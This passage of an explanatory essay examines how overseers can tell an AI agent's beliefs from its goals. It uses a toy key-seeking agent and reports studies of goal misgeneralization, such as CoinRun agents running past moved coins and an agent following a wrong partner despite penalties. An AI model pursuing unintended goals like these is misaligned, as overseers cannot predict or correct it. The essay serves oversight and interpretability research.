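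The left side is the total value of the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the total value of the two unacceptable ones. Since the totals are equal, the acceptable policies can't both be worth more than both of the others. Abel and Ho report a 2021 theorem that every finite decision process has some set of acceptable policies that no such reward can separate from the rest. The overseers couldn't read the goal "use matching keys" from the meaning of a single symbol, because it isn't a goal of reaching any one kind of thing.

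Conversely, different rewards can express the same goal. Engineers often add rewards for progress, such as a small gain for each step towards a key. If the agent also loses a corresponding amount for each step back, its best policy stays the same. Without the loss, it might do best to step back and forth forever. So even if an agent has a symbol for "closer to a key" that predicts reward, the agent may not value being close to keys for its own sake.

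### One walk, two explanations

When the key agent sees a red stone, S turns on and the agent walks over. The agent may want keys and S has misrepresented the stone, or it may want red objects and S is right. If it wants red objects, its behaviour is goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation competently pursues an unintended goal that was consistent with the intended one in training.

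The behaviour fits both explanations, so overseers will see an error of perception if they decide S means "key" and a wrong goal if they decide it means "red object". An error of perception calls for a better detector, while a wrong goal calls for rewards in situations where some keys aren't red or some red objects aren't keys. In an agent this simple, a better detector would fix the behaviour either way, because the policy pursues whatever triggers S. The difference matters more for an agent with several symbols and some ability to plan. Such an agent can make good use of a new key detector if it wants keys, but if it wants red objects, it may ignore the detector and find them by other means.

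The trade-off is general, because we need both a belief and a goal to explain an action, and we can often change one if we adjust the other to fit. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. It proves that behaviour alone doesn't determine this division, and that any reward function can fit the same behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. For instance, the key agent might like red objects and be good at reaching them, or it might hate them and always choose the worst actions for avoiding them.

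In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe an agent's beliefs and goals together, using an imaginary environment in which some event counts as success. The environment represents what the agent believes, and success represents what it wants. A description is permissible if no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. They prove that for every deterministic policy, there is an environment in which it is the only best policy. We can always choose an environment in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible. Described this way, the key agent would believe that it can't succeed unless it walks to everything that turns S on.

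McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a description would often be useful, but their framework has no way yet to rank descriptions. Most people would dismiss a description of an agent as fearing for its future, or as perfectly bad at avoiding what it hates. "Wants keys" and "wants red objects" are harder to dismiss because both are simple and natural.

Researchers can separate beliefs from goals by building in more assumptions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that tracks simulated agents as they travel to places that may or may not be available. It infers an agent's desires from a random selection of its trips, its beliefs from recent trips, and its present goal from the trip under way. The possible goals and beliefs are limited to a fixed list. The researchers knew the agents' true beliefs and desires, so they could confirm that the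 model had inferred the right ones. They don't argue that behaviour alone would reveal an agent's beliefs and desires.

### Giving the agent more evidence

Overseers can decide between the two explanations by giving the agent more evidence that the stone is not a key and seeing whether it turns away. An agent that wants keys should turn away, but one that wants red objects has no reason to. Abel and Ho suggest that combining goals with new knowledge in this way is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury will start to stretch after learning that stretching helps.

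The overseers can also give evidence about colour, which should have the opposite effect.

| Object | New evidence | If the agent wants keys | If the agent wants red objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red stone | A close look shows that it has no teeth | Turns away | Keeps going |
| Grey key under a red lamp | White light shows that it is grey | Keeps going | Turns away |
| Grey key | A close look shows its teeth | Approaches | Ignores it |

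The evidence has to be strong enough to make an agent that wants keys stop walking. Suppose the agent starts out 98% confident that a red object is a key, or odds of 49 to 1. Its second sensor reports "no teeth" for 99% of stones and, by mistake, for 2% of keys. One such report multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.99, lowering the agent's confidence to about 50%. A second, independent report lowers it to about 2%. An agent that wants keys might therefore keep walking after one report, and the overseers would be wrong to conclude that it wants red objects.

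The overseers should also freeze the agent's weights first, because an agent that is still learning will soon stop pursuing unrewarded stones whether its goal was keys or red objects.

A third possibility is that the agent has only a habit. Psychologists test for this by making an outcome less rewarding, for example by moving the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that its goal was to reach water. If it keeps going there, it may just be repeating what used to work. Likewise, an agent that keeps walking to stones after ample evidence that they aren't red may not want red objects.

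*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes the nearest real case. An agent in a 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could observe its past rewards. In training, it sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following as its penalties mounted, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

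The agent's goal may have been to follow its partner rather than to visit the spheres in the right order. Or it may have had the right goal but never learned to treat a penalty as a reason to stop following, because its partners in training had always been right. The researchers could test this by leaving the agent alone with the spheres. If it uses its rewards to work out the order, it can make use of such evidence, and a wrong goal becomes a more convincing explanation.

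### When the agent has no memory

Evidence can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent can retain it or has it in view when it acts. Suppose the key agent's policy responds only to whether S is on at this moment. After looking closely at the stone, the agent steps back, S turns on again, and the agent walks to the stone as before, however much evidence it has seen. The explanations "it wants keys but can't use the evidence" and "it wants red objects" then predict the same behaviour in every test, so there may be nothing in the agent's behaviour that makes one of them correct.

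Theories that rely on history could still assign S a meaning. Under Shea's theory, S would mean "key", because keys explain why training succeeded. But this meaning doesn't come from how the agent responds to evidence, and the overseers couldn't confirm it by testing the agent further.

A lack of memory can also stop a description from fitting for long. McGregor and colleagues show this with a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple form of the puzzle, a driver wants to leave a motorway at the second junction, but the two junctions look the same and she can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always exits, she leaves too early, and if she never exits, she misses both. Her best policy is to exit with some probability *p* at each junction. She then succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*p*, which peaks at 1/4 when *p* = 1/2.

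At the start, this policy fits the description "she wants the second exit and knows the road". After the first junction, a driver who had kept track would always take the next exit, but she takes it only half the time, so her behaviour no longer fits the beliefs she ought to have. We know what this driver wants because the puzzle states it, but someone who saw only her behaviour could not safely assume that her beliefs had kept up with the evidence.

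Engineers could add a memory to the key agent and retrain it, but the test would then reveal the new agent's goals. They can safely say only that the old agent walks to whatever turns S on.

### Goal misgeneralization in games

The first experiments on goal misgeneralization left much of this ambiguity unresolved. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

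They concluded that the agent had kept its abilities but was pursuing the wrong goal. However, when they introduced the idea, they also wrote that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position, which would make the failure at least partly perceptual.

The CoinRun agent's critic, which estimated future reward, also did not match its actor, which chose the moves. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the actor went straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. An overseer who took the state with the critic's highest estimate to be the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

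In another of their games, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but earned rewards only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It may have learned to pursue keys for their own sake, or it may still have expected to find more chests.

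Shah and colleagues avoid such questions by defining goals in terms of behaviour. They say an agent has a goal in some setting if we can view its behaviour there as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is also capable of what its designers intended. In one example, an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting many shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone, while an agent trained on 100-step episodes did not. We may be able to predict how many shields an agent will collect without knowing whether it values shields or expects more monsters. But we would need to know which it was to judge whether telling the agent that the monsters had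 gone would fix the problem.

Later work has concentrated on predicting and preventing these failures. Langosco and colleagues had already found that the CoinRun agent did much better if 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps to explain why ordinary training may not make enough use of such levels. Suppose 1% of the key agent's training levels contained only red stones and grey keys. An agent that followed colour would still earn 99% of the possible reward, so ordinary training, which maximizes average reward, might stop there. Another method is to minimize the agent's largest regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent earns. The colour-following agent would have the most regret possible in the unusual levels, so training would concentrate on them.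 The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible with approximate training on average reward but not with approximate training on the largest regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. They also need a way to generate the unusual levels.

Another approach is to ask a person which goal was intended. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any rewards. It formed two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, and a person chose between them by looking at images. The agent then went back for coins that a standard agent ran past. The study also shows that a success rate can be misleading. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%.

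Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents much like the key agent. Each learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, and most then learned to reach a second object. The researchers tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen. For each agent, they gave every object a score, so that the probability of choosing A over B was σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ turns any number into a probability. Scores based on some of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the other pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although training had not required this.

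Shape usually affected these preferences more than colour did. But in an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So we can't assume that an agent trained on red keys will follow colour, as the key agent does, or that it will follow shape. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, and that a feature the agent already valued could stop it from learning to value a new one. Two agents trained on the same two objects in opposite orders could therefore end up with different preferences.

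A score summarizes an agent's choices but not the reasons for them. Brown and Young found that training an agent on one feature could change how much it valued another, an effect they call feature confusion. If an agent trained on crosses also pursues plus signs, it may have come to value plus signs or may be mistaking them for crosses.

### Whether "misgeneralization" is the right word

*Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a blog post by the AI researcher Nate Soares, objects that the term "misgeneralization" combines two problems. In his example, an AI tells jokes and brings flowers during training, and seems to be trying to make people happy. Once it is more powerful, it might lock people in cells and fill them with opiates, because its concept of happiness differed from ours in extreme cases. Or it might lose interest in people, because it only ever wanted a mixture of other things, such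 as energy and memory, and pursuing them happened to produce kind behaviour in training.

Soares thinks the two AIs need different solutions. We would have to make the concept of happiness in the AI that fills people with opiates match ours, and get the AI that never pursued happiness to pursue a single concept in the first place. He finds "misgeneralization" misleading for both, but especially for the second, because it had no such concept to generalize wrongly. Similarly, he argues that our ancestors didn't misapply a concept of reproductive fitness when they invented condoms, because they had never pursued fitness under that concept.

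Some readers defend the word "misgeneralization". One takes "mis" to mean wrong by the programmer's standard, as when a programmer says that her software did the wrong thing. Another says that the behavioural goal misgeneralizes, meaning the goal we attribute to a system to predict what it does. In a reply, the team behind the CoinRun experiments would exclude the opiates case, because if the reward was for making people happy and the AI still earns it, the designers specified the wrong reward. Others think the two cases differ only in degree, since in both the AI acquired the wrong goal.

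The replies show that the word "misgeneralization" is usable if everyone takes the programmer's point of view, but Soares's distinction still matters for anyone who reads goals from symbols. If S means "key", the key agent has a concept of keys and misapplies it to red stones. But if S means "red object", the agent had no concept of keys to misapply. It treats red stones as it always treated red objects, so it misgeneralizes only from the overseers' point of view.

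Soares adds that an AI could fully understand what people mean by happiness and still not pursue it. For the same reason, finding an accurate symbol for keys in an agent wouldn't show that the agent wants keys.

### Looking for goals inside the network

Recent attempts to read goals from networks' internals have had mixed results. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports the most pessimistic result. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights, and the probes failed. They argue that many different sets of weights can realize the same goal, so goals leave no recognizable trace. This is weak evidence about reinforcement-learning agents, because the networks were simple classifiers, which have no goals on Butlin's account, and the probes received raw weights instead of the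 activity those weights produce. Running each network on a few examples might well have revealed its task.

Probes of an agent's internal activity have done better. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports using them to decode an agent's plans, first in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and then in another setting. The researchers probed for the direction from which the agent would approach each square, and the plans seemed to develop step by step. In the new setting, they found little evidence of the exact concept that had worked in Sokoban and had to use a variant. Anyone who reads plans this way has to guess which concepts the agent uses. Overseers who decoded the key agent's route to a red stone would learn where it was going, but not whether it mistook the stone for a key.

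To separate an agent's beliefs from its goals, researchers need to decode what it believes about its surroundings and ask whether its actions make sense given those beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The model received a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Probes reconstructed a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, with up to about 76% of the squares correct. The predicted positions of the goal and the agent were off by less than two squares on average.

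The researchers then found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. If the model was acting on the decoded map, these moves were still aimed at the goal but relied on a mistaken layout of the grid. The equivalent finding for the key agent would be that it represented the stone as a key.

Some of these matches may be luck. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so a move that is wrong on the real grid has a good chance of being right on an inaccurate map. The decoded map could explain 88.4% of wrong moves in the most open grids where the model made mistakes, but only 37.4% in the densest mazes, where fewer moves are optimal. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid (about 87%) slightly better than the decoded map (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model's sense of position is imprecise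 and that choosing a single best guess hides this. The decoded maps explained more moves when they allowed several candidate positions, but allowing more positions would make more moves count as optimal even if this suggestion were wrong.

There is also little evidence so far that the model uses the decoded information where the probes found it. When the researchers changed the model's activity in a single layer at the probed positions, it chose the same moves. They could change its moves only by editing every layer at once, at certain other positions in the text.

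Arghal and colleagues also gave the model a real version of the key problem by putting a useless key in a grid with no door. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two paths were equally short and only one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That could mean that the key was itself a goal, or that the model's only goal was to reach the goal square and it represented the key as helpful for that. These explanations are easy to test further in a language model. The researchers could add a sentence to the prompt stating that there are no doors and that the key does nothing, then check whether the model still goes out of its way to collect it.

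## Whether oversight needs a theory of content

Researchers could find out why a language model picks up a useless key without deciding what makes one of its internal states mean "key". Views differ on whether overseers can always work this way. One view is that they can't, because anyone who interprets a symbol already relies on some theory of content and will locate errors in the wrong place if that theory is wrong. Another is that overseers only need to predict behaviour, and that content fixed by an agent's history can't help with that. A third is that they should write down when each symbol ought to be on and check that it is on then, whatever it means to the agent.

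### Theories built into research methods

Wentworth and Petersen argue in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* that researchers who look for correlations assume an informational theory of content. The philosopher David Chalmers extends this point to other methods in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers who train a probe assume that a state represents what it carries information about. Those who use causal tracing, which involves changing a network's internal activity and observing the output, assume that a state's meaning depends on its effects.

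His main example of causal tracing is a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues of the language model GPT-J, which completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They scrambled the activity for the tower's name so that the model stopped answering "Paris", then restored the original activity in different places to see what brought the answer back. Part of a middle layer turned out to be important. Retraining such a layer can make a model say that the tower is in Rome and advise people to fly there to see it. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the retraining may have changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is, such as what the model says about location when the tower's name comes up.

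Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a case in which philosophers' ideas about content improved the experiments. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a language model's activity whether a statement was true, and presented this as extracting the model's beliefs. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes generalized poorly, and argued that a state is not a belief unless the model uses it in ways that suit the state's content. Marks and Tegmark then built new data sets and intervened on the activity to check that it affected the model's outputs.

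Williams and colleagues also report Harding's objection to a method that deletes from a network's activity whatever a simple probe could use to detect a property. She argues that the method can't distinguish the content researchers have in mind from confounding content. On the key agent's training images, for example, deleting whatever separates keys from stones would also delete information about colour. If the agent then stopped walking to keys, the researchers wouldn't know whether losing the information about keys or the information about colour was responsible.

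An error can also lie in the researchers' tools. One reader of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue imagines a "cat" feature that activates for raccoons. The network's cat detector may be wrong, or the tool that extracted the feature may have drawn its boundaries badly. Even if the detector is wrong, later layers may correct the error. Overseers should therefore check whether the network goes on to treat the raccoon as a cat before they conclude that the network is mistaken.

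These are good reasons to think carefully about what would justify a label, but weaker reasons to think overseers must know which theory of content is true. Further tests exposed the faults in the Eiffel Tower edit and the belief probes, and someone with no view about content could have run those tests after noticing that a label had led to a false prediction.

### The identical-weights argument

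Some readers of the dialogue think prediction is all that matters. One says interpretability is about what a network does, and that no set of labels is the right one. For this reader, a mixed or mistaken feature matters only if it does something its label wouldn't lead us to expect. Another treats "this feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge" as shorthand for a set of predictions, such as what the model will talk about if researchers amplify the feature.

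The key agent's twin makes the case against historical content sharper. A second team rewarded this twin for touching anything red, but training gave it exactly the same weights. The argument has seven steps:

1. The two agents have the same weights and are in the same internal state.
2. Agents with the same weights and internal state respond in the same way to the same inputs.
3. So the two agents would do the same thing in any situation.
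4. S means "key" in one agent and "red object" in the other, only because their histories differ.
5. So this difference in meaning makes no difference to what either agent would do.
6. Overseers should care only about what an agent would do.
7. So a difference in meaning that depends on history alone should not matter to overseers.

The philosopher Stephen Stich made a similar argument about people in 1978. He imagined copying a person atom for atom and claimed that the original and the copy would share every psychological property. But the content of a belief about water seems to depend partly on the believer's surroundings, so an explanatory psychology could not use such contents. Stich later wrote, in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, that he had offered little support for the claim about copies because he thought it was obvious. The argument about overseers needs less support because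 it concerns what is useful to them rather than what psychology should study.

The second premise is true if we state it carefully. If the agents act partly at random, they have the same probability of taking each action. If they are still learning, their internal state must include everything the training program carries from one update to the next.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the theory of content. It holds on Shea's account, and on Millikan's if we apply it in the same way, but it fails on Neander's, which gives both agents the content "red object". The argument therefore doesn't count against contents that depend on how an agent works now, because the twins share those contents.

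One reply is that overseers can't observe everything an agent would do, and its history helps them predict the rest. This is true even though the weights determine the behaviour, because nobody can work out a large network's behaviour just by reading its weights. For example, the training records show that colour and shape always went together, so there is good reason to test the agent on grey keys.

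But the twins trained on the same objects. Their histories differ only in what the reward program checked, and what it checked is misleading evidence about how the first agent will behave. An overseer who learned that S means "key" and expected the agent to ignore red stones would be wrong. What a program rewards is better evidence when training is more varied. If 50 of the thousand objects had been grey keys, only the first team would have rewarded them, and the agents' weights would probably have differed.

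The reward program also helps overseers predict what future agents will learn. Suppose both teams add 250 grey keys and 250 red stones to their training. The first team's next agent will probably learn to recognize keys, while the second team's training will reinforce following colour even more strongly. Overseers therefore need to know what training rewards. They can find this out by reading the program, without a theory on which S means whatever the program rewards.

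History can matter for reasons other than prediction, so the sixth premise is too strong. A forged banknote might be physically identical to a real one and buy the same things, but the police would still care who printed it. Similarly, investigators may want to know whether an agent failed at the job it was trained for, which would suggest that the training was too narrow, or did the wrong job well, which would suggest that the team had rewarded the wrong thing.

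**Content as a short description.** Another reply is that content makes predictions manageable. Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation may predict a system's behaviour better, but he thinks it may be too hard for people to follow, miss useful generalizations and fail to tell us why the system acted. If the key agent has a million 16-bit weights, they fill two megabytes, but the five words "it walks to red objects" predict most of what the agent does.

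This also gives us a reason to reject some strange descriptions, such as McGregor and colleagues' example in which an agent believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does. Such a description has to list the agent's whole policy, so it is no shorter than the policy itself.

This is a good defence of talking about content, but it doesn't extend to content that depends on history alone. The twins behave alike, so "it looks for red objects" predicts the walks of both. "It looks for keys, but mistakes red stones for keys and overlooks grey keys" predicts the same walks but is longer, so brevity favours "red object" for both agents.

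Chalmers's notion of narrow content suits this purpose. Narrow content depends only on a system's internal states, so the twins must share it. He suggests that an interpreter can usually replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here" without losing much. For S, the equivalent might be "reddish thing in view".

The twins would soon behave differently if each kept learning from its own team's rewards. The first agent would stop approaching red stones after seven unrewarded approaches, while its twin would be rewarded every time. If the teams swapped reward programs, the twin would be the one to stop. The difference comes from the rewards they receive from now on, since with the same rewards and experiences they would make the same updates indefinitely.

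An agent's tendency to correct itself in a particular direction affects its future, so forward-looking content could matter to an overseer. But the twins share that tendency too. Shea allows new learning to create content in a system with no relevant past. According to Landau and Keren, he thinks Swampman would have no settled contents at first but would acquire them through feedback from his surroundings. If the twins learned together for long enough, their shared history might give S the same content in both.

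So the argument succeeds against using purely historical content to predict what a particular agent will do. Overseers have another reason to be careful with such content. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which defends modest attributions of beliefs and desires to language models, points out that objections based on causal history rely on strong, contested claims about what history a mental state requires.

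### Content as a gloss

On Egan's view, overseers could talk about content without looking for a special relation that fixes it. Egan explains in the *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that a scientific theory describes the causes inside a system and the reliable correlations between its states and its surroundings. Content is an informal gloss on this account, and we choose the gloss to suit our purposes. We might say that the frog's signal means "fly" to explain its place in its environment, "frog food" to explain its survival, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how its prey-catching mechanism works.

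In the same way, one engineer could interpret S as "key" to explain why the agent earned rewards, and another could interpret it as "red object" while repairing the encoder. The agent's response to a red stone is an error only on the first interpretation. The engineers agree on all the causes, since both know that S responds to redness and that only keys were red in training. Those two facts are enough to explain why the agent succeeded before the move and failed afterwards.

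Orlandi (2026), in a review of Frances Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that a state can have real content even if we can't specify it exactly. Orlandi argues that how the mechanism works and where it operates make some attributions better than others, whatever our interests. Orlandi adds that a realist will explain why glosses predict behaviour so well by saying that the states really do have content. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) also argues against Egan that content has a real explanatory role in some parts of neuroscience.

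Overseers can usually leave this dispute open, because Egan also expects a gloss to fit the causes and correlations. Neither side would let them say that S means "grey stone". The greater danger is that someone will choose a gloss after seeing the results. A company that wanted to report few errors could call S a "red object" detector, and one that wanted to blame its camera supplier could call it a faulty "key" detector. Overseers can prevent this by deciding what they require of S before they test it.

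### Writing a specification

A specification for S might require it to be on whenever a key is in view, in any colour or light, and off otherwise, with errors on at most 1% of test objects. S made 204 errors by this standard in the earlier test on 400 objects, so it fails. We can conclude this without agreeing on what S means to the agent.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, test a related view in a dialogue with Alfred, an imaginary AI developer who has no use for theories of content. Alfred says that SkinVision, a program that assesses moles, doesn't literally tell a doctor anything. He suggests that the programmer is the one speaking. His opponent asks what if a perverse programmer made it print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" instead of "Malignancy chance = 73%". If the programmer's intentions determine the meaning, SkinVision would then be legal software.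 Alfred protests that its training made it a medical detector, and so he appeals to its history.

Someone who relies on specifications can answer more easily. The altered program fails any sensible specification for legal software, though its underlying calculations may still meet one for assessing moles. We can use a specification to judge whether a system is fit for a stated use without settling what the system is about.

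However, passing a test is weaker evidence than it seems. Cappelen and Dever discuss a network that detected stop signs well in training. We know only that it responds to some complicated property that usually accompanied stop signs in the training photographs. Changes too small for people to notice can make one appear without the other, so we can't assume that the detector will be reliable on new photographs. They conjecture that a satisfactory theory of when to trust such a detector would come close to being a theory of content.

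This seems partly right. To predict how S will do on new objects, overseers need to know what it responds to and when that goes with being a key, but not whether S is wrong about a red stone by its own standard. The pattern of failures also helps with repairs. Of the 204 errors, 200 were on grey keys and red stones, so a better camera might remove the other four but would leave those 200.

How much more overseers need depends on how they use the symbol. Alfred compares his software to a hammer, which only has to work. If a pedestrian detector is wired to a car's brakes, he cares only that the car stops. But if the detector beeps to warn a driver, the driver has to know what the beep means.

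### Proving a rule

Suppose overseers want to prove that a self-driving car always stops for pedestrians. The car's three symbols have only eight possible combinations, so a program can check them all. It finds that the rule says "stop" in all four in which "pedestrian" is on. This proves that:

*If the "pedestrian" symbol is on, the car stops.*

To reach the conclusion they want, the overseers also need a second premise:

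*If a person is on the road, the "pedestrian" symbol is on.*

They have to test this rather than prove it from the rule, because it depends on the network that reads the images. If the symbol misses one pedestrian in a thousand, the car will fail to stop for at most one in a thousand. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than this, they need to test about 3,000 independent scenes with pedestrians and find no misses, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The scenes also have to resemble the ones the car will meet.

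Marconato and colleagues warn that incorrect grounding undermines this proof. Here it does so only if the symbol stays off for some pedestrians, since a wrong meaning alone does no harm. A symbol that meant "pedestrian or red light" would support the full guarantee if it never missed a pedestrian, while one that meant "pedestrian" but missed one in ten at night would support a much weaker guarantee.

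Other rules need the converse premise. To prove that an ambulance in an emergency drives on whenever the road is clear, overseers need the "pedestrian" symbol to be off when nobody is there. If it also turns on for red lights, the ambulance will wait at every red light. Overseers can work out from each rule which errors would undermine it and write the specification to limit those errors.

### Accepting an explanation

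A symbol must meet more conditions to explain an action. If the car reports that it stopped because of a red light, the report is true only if the symbol caused the stop and there was a red light. Suppose the "red light" symbol also turns on for pedestrians, and that out of 1,000 stops, 850 are at red lights and 150 are for pedestrians with no red light. The symbol is on at every stop, so the explanation is false for 150 of them, or 15%. Overseers could still use the symbol to prove that the car stops at every red light.

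Cappelen and Dever describe Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. They argue that she is owed a reason and that reasons have content, so we can't give her one without saying what the system's states mean. Suppose the bank tells her that a symbol called "unstable income" was on. Lucie may find a steadier job and reapply, but if the symbol responds to her postcode, the bank will refuse her again. The symbol's name has to fit what it responds to, including in situations Lucie might create by acting on the explanation.

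If the symbol normally tracks unstable income but was wrongly applied to Lucie, it misrepresented her, and the bank should reassess her and look for similar cases. If it tracks postcodes, the problem is a label mismatch, and every explanation that used the name is suspect. The bank can find out which is true by checking the symbol on other applicants, without first settling whether the symbol gets its meaning from its history or its present use.

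Even naming a system's symbols correctly may not be enough for oversight. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A represented outcome could also be either a goal or merely something the system expects. He therefore proposes that researchers try to build "thought logs". For a chess program, one entry might record the goal of winning, and another an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win. A list of active symbols doesn't contain this information, and current methods are far from producing such logs.

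The table sets out how overseers can recognize and respond to each kind of failure.

| Failure | Sign in tests | What to do | Proofs and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The symbol responds wrongly under every plausible meaning, as S does to grey stones in glare | Find out where the errors fall and improve the detector for those cases | State the error rate, and check whether these errors undermine the rule |
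| Label mismatch | The symbol consistently follows something other than its name | Rename it; if the policy needs the intended concept, train a symbol on examples that separate the two | Recheck proofs and withdraw explanations that used the old name |
| Indeterminacy | Several meanings fit the symbol's responses and uses equally well | Describe what turns the symbol on; if the meanings call for different responses, specify the right one and train for it | Use only wording that is true under all the remaining meanings |
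| Misuse | The symbols are accurate, but changing an irrelevant one changes the action, or changing the relevant one does not | Leave the detector alone; remove the irrelevant symbol, or retrain the policy where the two symbols disagree | Check which symbol caused the action before giving it as the reason |
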